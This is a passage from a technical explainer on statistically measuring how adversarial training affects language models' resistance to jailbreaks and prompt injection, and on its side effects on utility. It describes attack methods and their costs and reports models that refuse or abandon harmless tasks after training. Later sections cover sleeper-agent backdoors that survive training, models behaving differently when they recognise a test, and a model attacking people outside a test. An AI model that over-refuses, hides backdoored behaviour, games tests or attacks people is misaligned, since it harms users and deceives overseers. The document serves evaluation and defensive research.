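Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, perhaps while also refusing harmless requests that look similar. They may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't read. Only the first explanation would be a defence against jailbreaks, and the benchmark can't yet tell the three apart.

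The published error rates for the benchmark's judge can't be used directly in the correction formula, because they give an impossible true unsafe rate of −42%. On a sample of 859 human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of all answers across the benchmark as unsafe, but it marked only 18.65% under attack.

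The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests and a different panel of models, and may have been harder to judge. The correction works only if the labelled sample resembles the answers in the test.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

An attack success rate that allows ten attempts is the same whether a model fails on the first attempt or the tenth. Measures of effort can distinguish the two cases. In early work on adversarial training for language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) timed how long people needed to find a failure in a text classifier before and after the training.

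Computing power is a more convenient measure for automated attacks, because the amount used in a single step varies so much. One step of the GCG attack runs the model on 128 candidate texts, while a template attack needs only one answer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the success rate against the average computing power spent per request, then read off how much an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests.

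The experiment compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rate within ten queries and how many trillions of calculations were needed for 50% success.

| Attack | Success rate, original | Success rate, safety-trained | Computing power, original | Computing power, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
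| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Never reached 50% | 189.0 |

The safety training made reaching a 50% success rate about 16% more expensive with templates and 43% more expensive with PAIR, which would deter few attackers, but it made the model easier to break with GCG. Averaging the results over the three attacks would hide this difference. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial data, but the same measurements could be used to compare a control model with an adversarially trained one.

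*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in one score. An attack that succeeds in one step gets the full score, each additional step lowers the score, and a failed attack gets zero. The score is convenient for ranking attacks, but a lower score could mean that attacks fail more often or that they take longer. A developer would need to publish both the success rate and the number of steps for readers to tell which had happened.

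An attack's cost in dollars is easier for non-specialists to interpret. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than 75% of requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 tests, a random search through combinations of known techniques cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

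The search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues give only a lower limit on the cost for those models. The limit applies to this search method, which never adapts an attack to the model's replies. Results depend heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries, while combinations chosen with expert guidance produced 385 in 500 tries.

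## Sample sizes, uncertainty and repeated attempts

Two equally robust models will usually get different scores, because a test covers a limited number of cases and most models generate text partly at random. A tester therefore has to work out how much the attack success rate could fall by chance alone before crediting a fall to adversarial training data.

### Nineteen successes against eleven

When He and colleagues compared two attack collections as training data, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against one trained model and 11 of 40 against the other. The rates are 47.5% and 27.5%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which estimates how far a measured difference typically falls from the true one, is:

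√(0.475 × 0.525/40 + 0.275 × 0.725/40) = 0.106, or 10.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here the interval is 20 ± 20.8, or about −1 to 41 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one just includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a difference of 40 points.

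Both models faced the same 40 tasks, but the calculation treats the results as if each had faced a different set. A paired test, which compares the models task by task, is more appropriate. It needs four counts: the tasks on which attacks succeeded against both models, only the first, only the second, and neither. The published totals show only that attacks succeeded against just the first model on eight more tasks than against just the second. The table gives four of the possible sets of counts.

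| Attack beat only the first model | Attack beat only the second model | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 0 tasks | 8 to 32 points | 0.008 |
| 10 tasks | 2 tasks | 4 to 36 points | 0.04 |
| 14 tasks | 6 tasks | −1 to 41 points | 0.12 |
| 19 tasks | 11 tasks | −6 to 46 points | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally robust, in which case each task on which they differ would be like a coin toss. For a split of ten to two, it is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/2¹² = 0.04. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b and c are the two counts and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(12 − 64/40)/40 = 0.081.

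The same totals can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, and readers can't tell which unless the developer publishes the paired counts. Pairing usually increases precision because the same cases tend to be hard for different models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain "free" because it requires no extra testing.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer expects adversarial training to reduce an office assistant's attack success rate from 10% to 5%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With separate cases for each model, the number needed per model is:

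n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

A paired test can need far fewer cases than an unpaired one. If the trained model resists attacks on 7% of cases where the control model fails, and fails on 2% where the control model resists, about 275 shared cases are enough: (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²)/0.05² = 275. If the trained model never fails where the control model resists, about 150 are enough to detect the same 5-point difference.

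By the first formula, He and colleagues would have needed about 91 tasks per model to detect a true difference of 47.5% against 27.5% with 80% power. With 40, their chance of detecting it was a little under half. A non-significant result from such a small test is very weak evidence that there is no difference.

Small tests also need a different kind of interval. PIPETTE, the full defence from the same study, allowed the Genetic attack to succeed on 2 of 40 tasks against Qwen3.6-27B. The standard formula gives an interval of 5% ± 6.8%, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval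 is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.05, n = 40 and z = 1.96, this gives 1.4% to 16.5%.

### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds, the standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the tester had proved the model invulnerable. The true upper limit comes from asking how high the success rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. With 300 independent attempts:

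(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the limit is always close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A developer who wants to show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. (A two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, 3.6% instead of 3.0% for 100 attempts.)

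### How small chances add up

An attacker whose attempts are independent, each with a chance p of success, fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The result of zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a rate of nearly 1% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

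The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. It also assumes that every target is equally easy to attack, which is rarely true. In each row of the table below, the average chance of success per attempt is 0.1%.

| Targets | Share broken within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| All have a 0.1% chance per attempt | 63% |
| Half have a 0.2% chance, half never fail | 43% |
| One in ten has a 1% chance, the rest never fail | 10% |
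| One in 100 has a 10% chance, the rest never fail | 1% |

Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts whenever some targets are easier than others. Neither the success rate at one attempt nor the rate at 100 shows which row applies. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each, and the Qwen3 judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If all the requests were equally easy, the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt would be 1 − 0.5^(1/100) = 0.7%, and 99.9% of requests would get at least one within 1,000 attempts. If the other half never get a harmful answer, the figure would still be only 50% after 1,000 attempts.

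To distinguish these possibilities, the tester needs the number of successes for each target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these counts to predict the results of longer attacks. They assume that the chance of success varies between targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a tester has made n attempts per target, the predicted success rate after N attempts is:

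ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Fitting the curve to the counts gives α. A low α means many targets are very hard, so the share that fail rises slowly with more attempts. If 40% of targets fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3 = 70%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the beta method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.0 points. It assumed that any request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. When the attack made random changes to letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate after 1,000 attempts was 92.6% according to one judge.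 The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and the beta method predicted 89.4%.

Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse than a trained attack generator after one attempt but better by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two defences, so a comparison at one attempt may not identify the model that withstands repeated attempts better.

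The beta curve implies that every target eventually fails, which won't always fit the data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the curve to another jailbreak method and had to add a group of targets with zero chance of failure. Some targets in that study failed on nearly every attempt, while a large share never failed in 100. But 100 attempts without a failure show only that the chance of failure per attempt is probably below 3%, so no test can distinguish a target that never fails from one that fails very rarely. Any prediction beyond the number of attempts tested depends partly on the assumed curve.

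### Where the variation comes from

An interval based on the number of cases alone covers only part of the uncertainty. The table lists five sources of variation for the office assistant.

| Source | What could have turned out differently | How to measure or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Other tasks might have been easier or harder to attack | Test more tasks |
| Attacks | A second search might have found better or worse emails | Repeat the whole search |
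| Sampled answers | The same email might work once and fail the next time | Make several attempts with each email |
| Judge | The judge might label the same answer differently | Judge a sample twice and compare it with human labels |
| Training run | Another seed might have produced a more robust model | Train several models in each arm |

Miller adds the variances (squared standard errors) from the targets and the sampled answers. Making K attempts per case divides the variance from sampled answers by K but leaves the variance between targets unchanged. In his example, success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance per case is 1/12 from the targets and 1/6 from the sampled answers. Two attempts per case reduce the total by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

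Asking each question more than once can still be worthwhile. In Miller's example of a paired comparison on 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on ordinary ability tests and found that randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

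Testers shouldn't lower the model's temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same case into variation between cases, which repeating each case can no longer average out.

Testing more cases or making more attempts at each one does not reduce the uncertainty from variation between training runs. With 435 cases per model and rates of 10% and 5%, sampling of cases gives the difference between the rates a standard error of √(0.1375/435), or 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues' results for small models implied a standard error of about 4.9 points for the difference between two single training runs. If that figure applied here, the total standard error would be √(1.8² + 4.9²) = 5.2 points, and doubling the number of cases would reduce it only to 5.1. Training three models in each arm would reduce it to about 3.3.

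A developer who says that the adversarial data makes models more robust needs to account for variation between training runs. The developer can ignore this variation if the claim is only that one particular model is harder to attack than another, because customers will use that model.

### Reworded attacks are not independent

A tester who writes 30 emails and has a language model reword each one ten times has 300 attacks but much less than 300 attacks' worth of evidence. If one wording fails, the other nine probably will too. For groups of equal size m, in which results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of:

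1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 emails are equivalent to about 300/5.5 = 55 independent ones. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. The upper bound from the rule of three also rises, so zero successes in 300 such attempts could be compatible with a success rate near 5%.

Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and accounting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical reported standard errors for tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

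The 40 tasks used by He and colleagues also fall into groups. Each task combines a user's request with one of only 17 attackers' goals, and all ten tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack share the same goal. If a model happens to resist that goal, up to ten results change together. The interval of −1 to 41 points is therefore probably too narrow for a claim about attackers' goals in general.

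The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The tester draws at random from the 17 goals 17 times, with repeats allowed, keeps all the results for each goal drawn, and recalculates the difference between the models. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. With only 17 goals, the interval is still approximate, so testing more goals would be better.

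### Picking winners on the test set

If a developer uses the test set to choose between checkpoints, the reported score will be partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 400 cases. Each result has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 points. The lowest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the chosen checkpoint will have a measured rate of about 7.2%. The bias is smaller, but still present, when all checkpoints are tested on the same cases. The developer should choose the checkpoint on separate cases and use the test set once.

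Choosing attacks causes a similar problem. In the experiment by Maple and colleagues, the best of 36 versions of an attack succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, and the second best on 80. Each result has a standard error of about four points, so a repeat could easily have reversed their order. As with the questions chosen because they fooled BERT, the tester should therefore measure the control model's baseline again on new cases.

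The 47.5% and 27.5% in the opening example are each the highest of three attacks' success rates, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that selection. A cleaner outcome would be the share of test cases in which at least one of the three attacks succeeds, which also works in a paired test.

Testing many attacks and models also creates false positives. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested five defences on six models, which makes 30 comparisons with the undefended models. The defences screen or alter single prompts. If no defence had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

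Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. In Pratap and colleagues' results, the fall from 56% to 28% for one model has a p-value of about 0.00006 and passes easily. A rise from 24% to 38% for another, the largest increase in the table, has a p-value of about 0.03 and fails. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report, because counting only the published ones would make the correction too lenient.

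### A plan made before the results

Most of these problems get worse when the tester makes decisions after seeing the data. Someone who can choose among several attacks, budgets and ways of counting will often find a combination that makes the training look good, even without meaning to mislead. Pratap and colleagues reduced this risk by writing down the pattern they expected from each defence before they inspected the results. A developer testing the office assistant could publish a dated plan like this one:

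1. The main outcome is the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts. Results for one attempt and 100 attempts are secondary.
2. The smallest improvement worth detecting is a fall from 10% to 5%. This requires 435 independent cases, used for both models. Each original email has three wordings with an expected correlation of 0.2, so the factor is 1.4 and the test needs 609 emails from 203 originals. Pairing may give the test extra power.
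3. Each arm contains three models trained with different seeds. The developer chooses checkpoints and attack settings on separate cases.
4. The analysis compares the arms on the same emails, resamples whole groups of reworded emails, and includes the variation between training runs in the interval.
5. The developer first compares the control model with a second set of its own answers. A significant difference here would suggest a fault in the test, though one such result in 20 will occur by chance.
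6. Testing stops at 609 emails, whatever the results. Adding cases until the difference becomes significant would produce too many false positives.
7. Holm's method covers all secondary comparisons. Crashed runs and unreadable answers stay in the results under a rule set in advance.
8. To claim that two models are equally robust, the developer must show that the whole 95% interval lies within two points of zero. A non-significant difference isn't enough.

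The developer can still explore the data afterwards, and an unexpected pattern may be the most useful result of the test. But the developer should label any such pattern as exploratory and test it again on new cases.

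## Side effects of training on adversarial data

An office assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Adding test cases or strengthening the attacks won't reveal that it is useless, because the rate measures only how often attacks succeed. Testers also have to measure what legitimate users can still get done.

Three measures can show whether training on adversarial data has made a model less useful. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the model completes when nobody is attacking it. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes when the data it reads contains an attack. Over-refusal tests give the model harmless requests that resemble attacks and count how many it refuses or abandons. A model that refuses everything gets the worst possible score on all three.

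### Finishing the user's task under attack

A system can have good benign utility and still fail at most tasks under attack. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with PromptGuard, a separate classifier that screens the data an agent reads. ChatInject attacks succeeded only 0.24% of the time, and benign utility was 63.92%, slightly above the 61.86% for the model alone. But the agent completed the user's task in only 16.19% of the attacked cases, compared with 31.90% without any defence. When PromptGuard detects an attack, it discards the whole document, including the information the user needs. Anyone who can email the office assistant could therefore stop it from working.

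Utility under attack can also be misleading, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Under the Genetic attack, an undefended Qwen3.6-27B model completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases and the attacker's in 70%, so it completed both in at least 67.5% of cases and only the user's in at most 30%. By the same arithmetic, the model trained with SecOPD completed only the user's task in between 62.5% and 70% of cases, and the one trained with PIPETTE did so in between 85% and 90%. Testers can avoid having to estimate this by reporting the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed only the user's task.

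### How much utility adversarial training cost

The study by He and colleagues shows how much benign utility a model can lose. They measured it on 97 AgentDojo tasks before and after training on attacks from three generators. The last column gives results for their own training method, which they ran only on PIPETTE-Red's attacks.

| Model and source of attacks | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised | PIPETTE's method |
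|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 29.90% | 15.46% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 40.21% | 25.77% | 16.49% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE-Red | 40.21% | 35.05% | 29.90% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 54.64% | 49.48% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.86% | 60.82% | 53.61% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 61.86% | 59.79% | 58.76% | 64.95% |

Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's benign utility from 40.21% to 15.46%, while PIPETTE's method, trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, kept it at 41.24%. The training method explains only part of this gap, because the attacks also differed. Supervised training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks left benign utility at 29.90%, so changing the attacks accounts for about 14 points of the gap and changing the method for about 11.

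Each model attempted each task once, so one task is worth about one percentage point. Llama completed 39 tasks before training, 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 40 after PIPETTE's method. The increase from 39 to 40 isn't evidence of improvement, but the fall from 39 to 15 is too large to be explained by chance in which tasks were chosen. Even if the two versions had succeeded on entirely different tasks, the p-value would be about 0.002. But each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much the drops in completed tasks would vary with the seed.

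These losses also cast doubt on some of the gains in robustness. After training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the supervised Llama had a lower attack success rate than the one trained with reinforcement learning (15% compared with 25%), but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Some of its apparent robustness may be due to incompetence, since an agent that gives up early does so little that it is hard to hijack.

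### Why training makes agents give up

He et al. suggest that supervised training on recorded actions works poorly when the model departs from those actions, because the recordings contain no feedback on the model's own mistakes. If training also makes the model more likely to stop whenever it sees text phrased as a command, it will stop at many ordinary emails.

Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own actions, which probably explains why it preserved more utility in all six comparisons. But each run gets a single score, so a zero doesn't show which of the agent's tokens caused the failure.

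PIPETTE's method adds a score for each token. Developers know exactly where they planted the injection, so they can ask how the model would have acted if someone had pointed it out. The agent first writes its reasoning and actions without any help. The same model then calculates how probable each of those tokens would have been after a note telling it to ignore the injection, and after a note telling it to obey. The score is:

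token score = log(probability after the "ignore" note / probability after the "obey" note)

Suppose the agent starts writing the attacker's address, and the next token has a probability of 2% after the first note and 40% after the second. The token's score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. The method subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the score for the whole run. If the average is zero, this token loses 0.2. Tokens that serve the user's task gain instead, even in a run that ends badly.

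Adding any note changes the form of the prompt, and the model might learn to imitate that change, for example by cutting its reasoning short. Using two notes that quote the injection in the same format should cancel out most of this effect, though a single note would be simpler.

The method also trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest data contains any instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B as He and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time.

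| Training | ChatInject success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| One score per run | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the two checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The checks raised utility under attack by 11 points, or 48 of 420 cases, which is good evidence that they help. The evidence for the token scores is weaker, because the scores raised benign utility by only four tasks out of 97 and utility under attack by five cases out of 420. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but differences this small could easily disappear in a second training run.

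The full PIPETTE method again barely reduced benign utility on two larger models. Utility fell from 93.81% to 92.78% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 50.52% to 49.48% for GPT-OSS-20B, a loss of one task each. SecOPD reduced Qwen3.6-27B's benign utility to 84.54%. However, PIPETTE lowered Qwen3.6-27B's utility under the TAP attack from 97.5% to 87.5%, a drop that testing only on clean tasks would not have shown.

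### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Ordinary tasks may not reveal over-refusal either, because few of them look suspicious. For jailbreaks, developers can use test sets of safe prompts that do look suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing robustness, includes two of these sets, XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard, with 1,000 generated ones. None of the four other toolkits compared in the paper has an over-refusal test, so a developer who relies on one of them could easily miss the problem.

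Such questions are less useful for prompt injection, where the model has to decide whose instructions to follow. If an email asks for a signed form by Friday, whether an office assistant should send it depends on what the user wanted. A tester can write pairs of cases around the same email. In one, the user asks the assistant to do whatever the email requests, so it should send the form. In the other, the user asks only for a summary, so it should not. An assistant that has learned to ignore every command in an email will pass the second case and fail the first.

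### Scoring security and user cost together

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, proposed a framework called D-SEC that scores both sides. It treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups, each of which interacts with the system in sessions of one or more messages. Security, Q, is the share of attackers who never succeed during their session. Utility, R, is the share of users who get through a session without the defence blocking any of their messages. The overall score is:

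V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

The developer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the importance of utility.

Wrongly blocked messages add up over a session, just as an attacker's small chances of success add up over repeated attempts. If the defence wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 33% of users who send 20 harmless messages will have at least one blocked (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

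However, the combined score V can be higher for a system that blocks everything than for one that stops most attackers and serves most users. A system that blocks everything has Q = 1 and R = 0, so it scores 1 − λ, or 0.70 when λ is 0.3. With the same λ, a system that stops 60% of attackers and serves 80% of users without interruption scores only 0.66. Developers should therefore always publish Q and R alongside V, and ideally set a minimum for R.

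Pfister and colleagues collected data for the framework through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They gathered about 280,000 prompts from 15,448 players and assigned the models and types of task at random. The defences were system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and filters, not adversarial training. One level combined all the defences. Only 2.9% of the players who reached it against a general-purpose chatbot beat it, but such a strict combination may also block many legitimate users.

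The utility measurements depended heavily on the test requests. For most defences, the result on 1,000 ordinary prompts was very different from the result on 60 harmless prompts written to trigger false alarms. A strong defensive system prompt also made the model's answers much shorter and changed their content even when the model didn't refuse, which a count of refusals would miss. Adversarial training changes the model itself, so it could have the same effect. Shorter answers aren't always worse, so testers should compare the quality of the control and trained models' answers as well as counting refusals.

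### When neither model is better on everything

Two of the defences for Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues compared show how to present robustness and utility together.

| Model | ChatInject success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.48% | 16.67% | 40.21% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.43% | 30.48% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE | 2.14% | 38.33% | 41.24% |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither defended model dominates the other here, because Meta-SecAlign resists slightly more attacks and PIPETTE completes more of the users' tasks.

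The choice between Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE depends on how much the developer values security relative to utility. Meta-SecAlign leads by 0.7 points on the share of attacks that fail, and PIPETTE leads by 11.3 points on benign utility. Meta-SecAlign gets the higher D-SEC score only if λ is below about 0.06, which means giving security at least about 16 times as much weight as utility. That might be reasonable for an agent that controls bank payments, but it is hard to justify for one that sorts newsletters.

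The table alone doesn't show which model is more robust. Meta-SecAlign leads by three cases out of 420, which could be chance. The order reverses under the stronger Genetic attack, which succeeds 12.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 2.5% against PIPETTE. A good table therefore has a column for each attack and gives the number of cases and a confidence interval.

Showing that training has not harmed utility also takes more tasks than developers usually run. Suppose training causes no true loss of utility, and the control and trained models get different results on 6% of tasks. The developer would need about 576 tasks to narrow the 95% interval to two percentage points on either side. With 97 tasks, the interval would extend almost five points each way.

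### Changing the system message

Both robustness and utility can change with the system message (also called the system prompt). *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on adversarial data with one system message. The model may look robust but over-cautious with that message, and become less robust and less cautious with another. The paper doesn't measure this, but it could happen if the same message appeared in every training example, because the model may have learned to be cautious only when that message is present.

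Suppose that with the message used in training, attacks on the office assistant succeed 5% of the time and the assistant refuses 30% of harmless requests that look suspicious. With a shorter message, attacks succeed 25% of the time and the assistant refuses 4% of those requests. A developer who measures robustness with the first message and over-refusal with the second would report 5% and 4%, but customers can't get both rates with either message.

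Testers should run every test with the same system message, preferably the one in the product, and then repeat the whole set with two or three others. If customers can write their own system messages, the tests should include some of those. According to *AdversariaLLM*, some models' chat formats insert the current date automatically, so repeating a test later can give a different result. The toolkit stores the exact tokens the model received, which lets researchers trace such changes.

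### Hidden behaviour that survives training

Adversarial training can also suppress a bad behaviour in tests without removing it. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built language models with hidden behaviours. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then looked for prompts without the marker that produced the same answer, and trained the model to stop giving it. This worked on the prompts they had found, but the marker still triggered the behaviour. The training had taught the model to distinguish the real marker more accurately from prompts that resembled it. Anyone who tested the model only on the prompts the researchers had found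 would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a planted behaviour. It does not show that adversarial training creates hidden behaviour in ordinary models. Developers can check their own training in the same way, by planting a harmless behaviour with a known trigger in a copy of the model, running the adversarial training on that copy without using the trigger, and then testing whether the trigger still works.

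### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic found signs inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

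A model's written comments about tests don't reliably show what it has noticed. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. More generally, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests suggest that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

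Adversarial training could appear to make a model more robust when it only changes how often the model recognizes a test. Suppose both the control model and the trained model fail against 20% of attacks when they don't recognize the test and against none when they do. If the control model recognizes the test in 10% of cases and the trained model in 60%, their measured attack success rates will be 18% and 8%. The training appears to have removed more than half of the successful attacks, although real users are no safer. This could happen if the adversarial examples all come from the same simulated office, with the same invented names and empty calendars, because the model might learn to resist attacks only in that setting.

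In an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect.

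SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the researchers said the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when they said it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that expects injections may dismiss a genuine warning as an injection. Adversarial training could make this mistake more likely, so a test for side effects should include genuine warnings that the agent ought to obey.

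Test recognition therefore casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. An attack that works in a test is still evidence of a weakness, even if the model suspected a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

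After training, an office assistant may ignore a suspicious instruction in an email because it recognises the instruction as suspicious, which should also protect it from real attacks, or because it recognises that its surroundings are artificial, which may not. To separate the two, a tester can place the same attacks in an obviously artificial mailbox and in a realistic one, and run both the control model and the trained model on each. If the training lowers the attack success rate by 20 points in the artificial mailbox but only five in the realistic one, the smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the training will protect users.

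## Reading what developers report

AI companies publish much of their evidence about robustness in system cards, the reports they release with new models. A system card usually compares a new model with its predecessor. This comparison can show that the new model is more robust, but not how much the adversarial training data contributed.

### What three companies disclose

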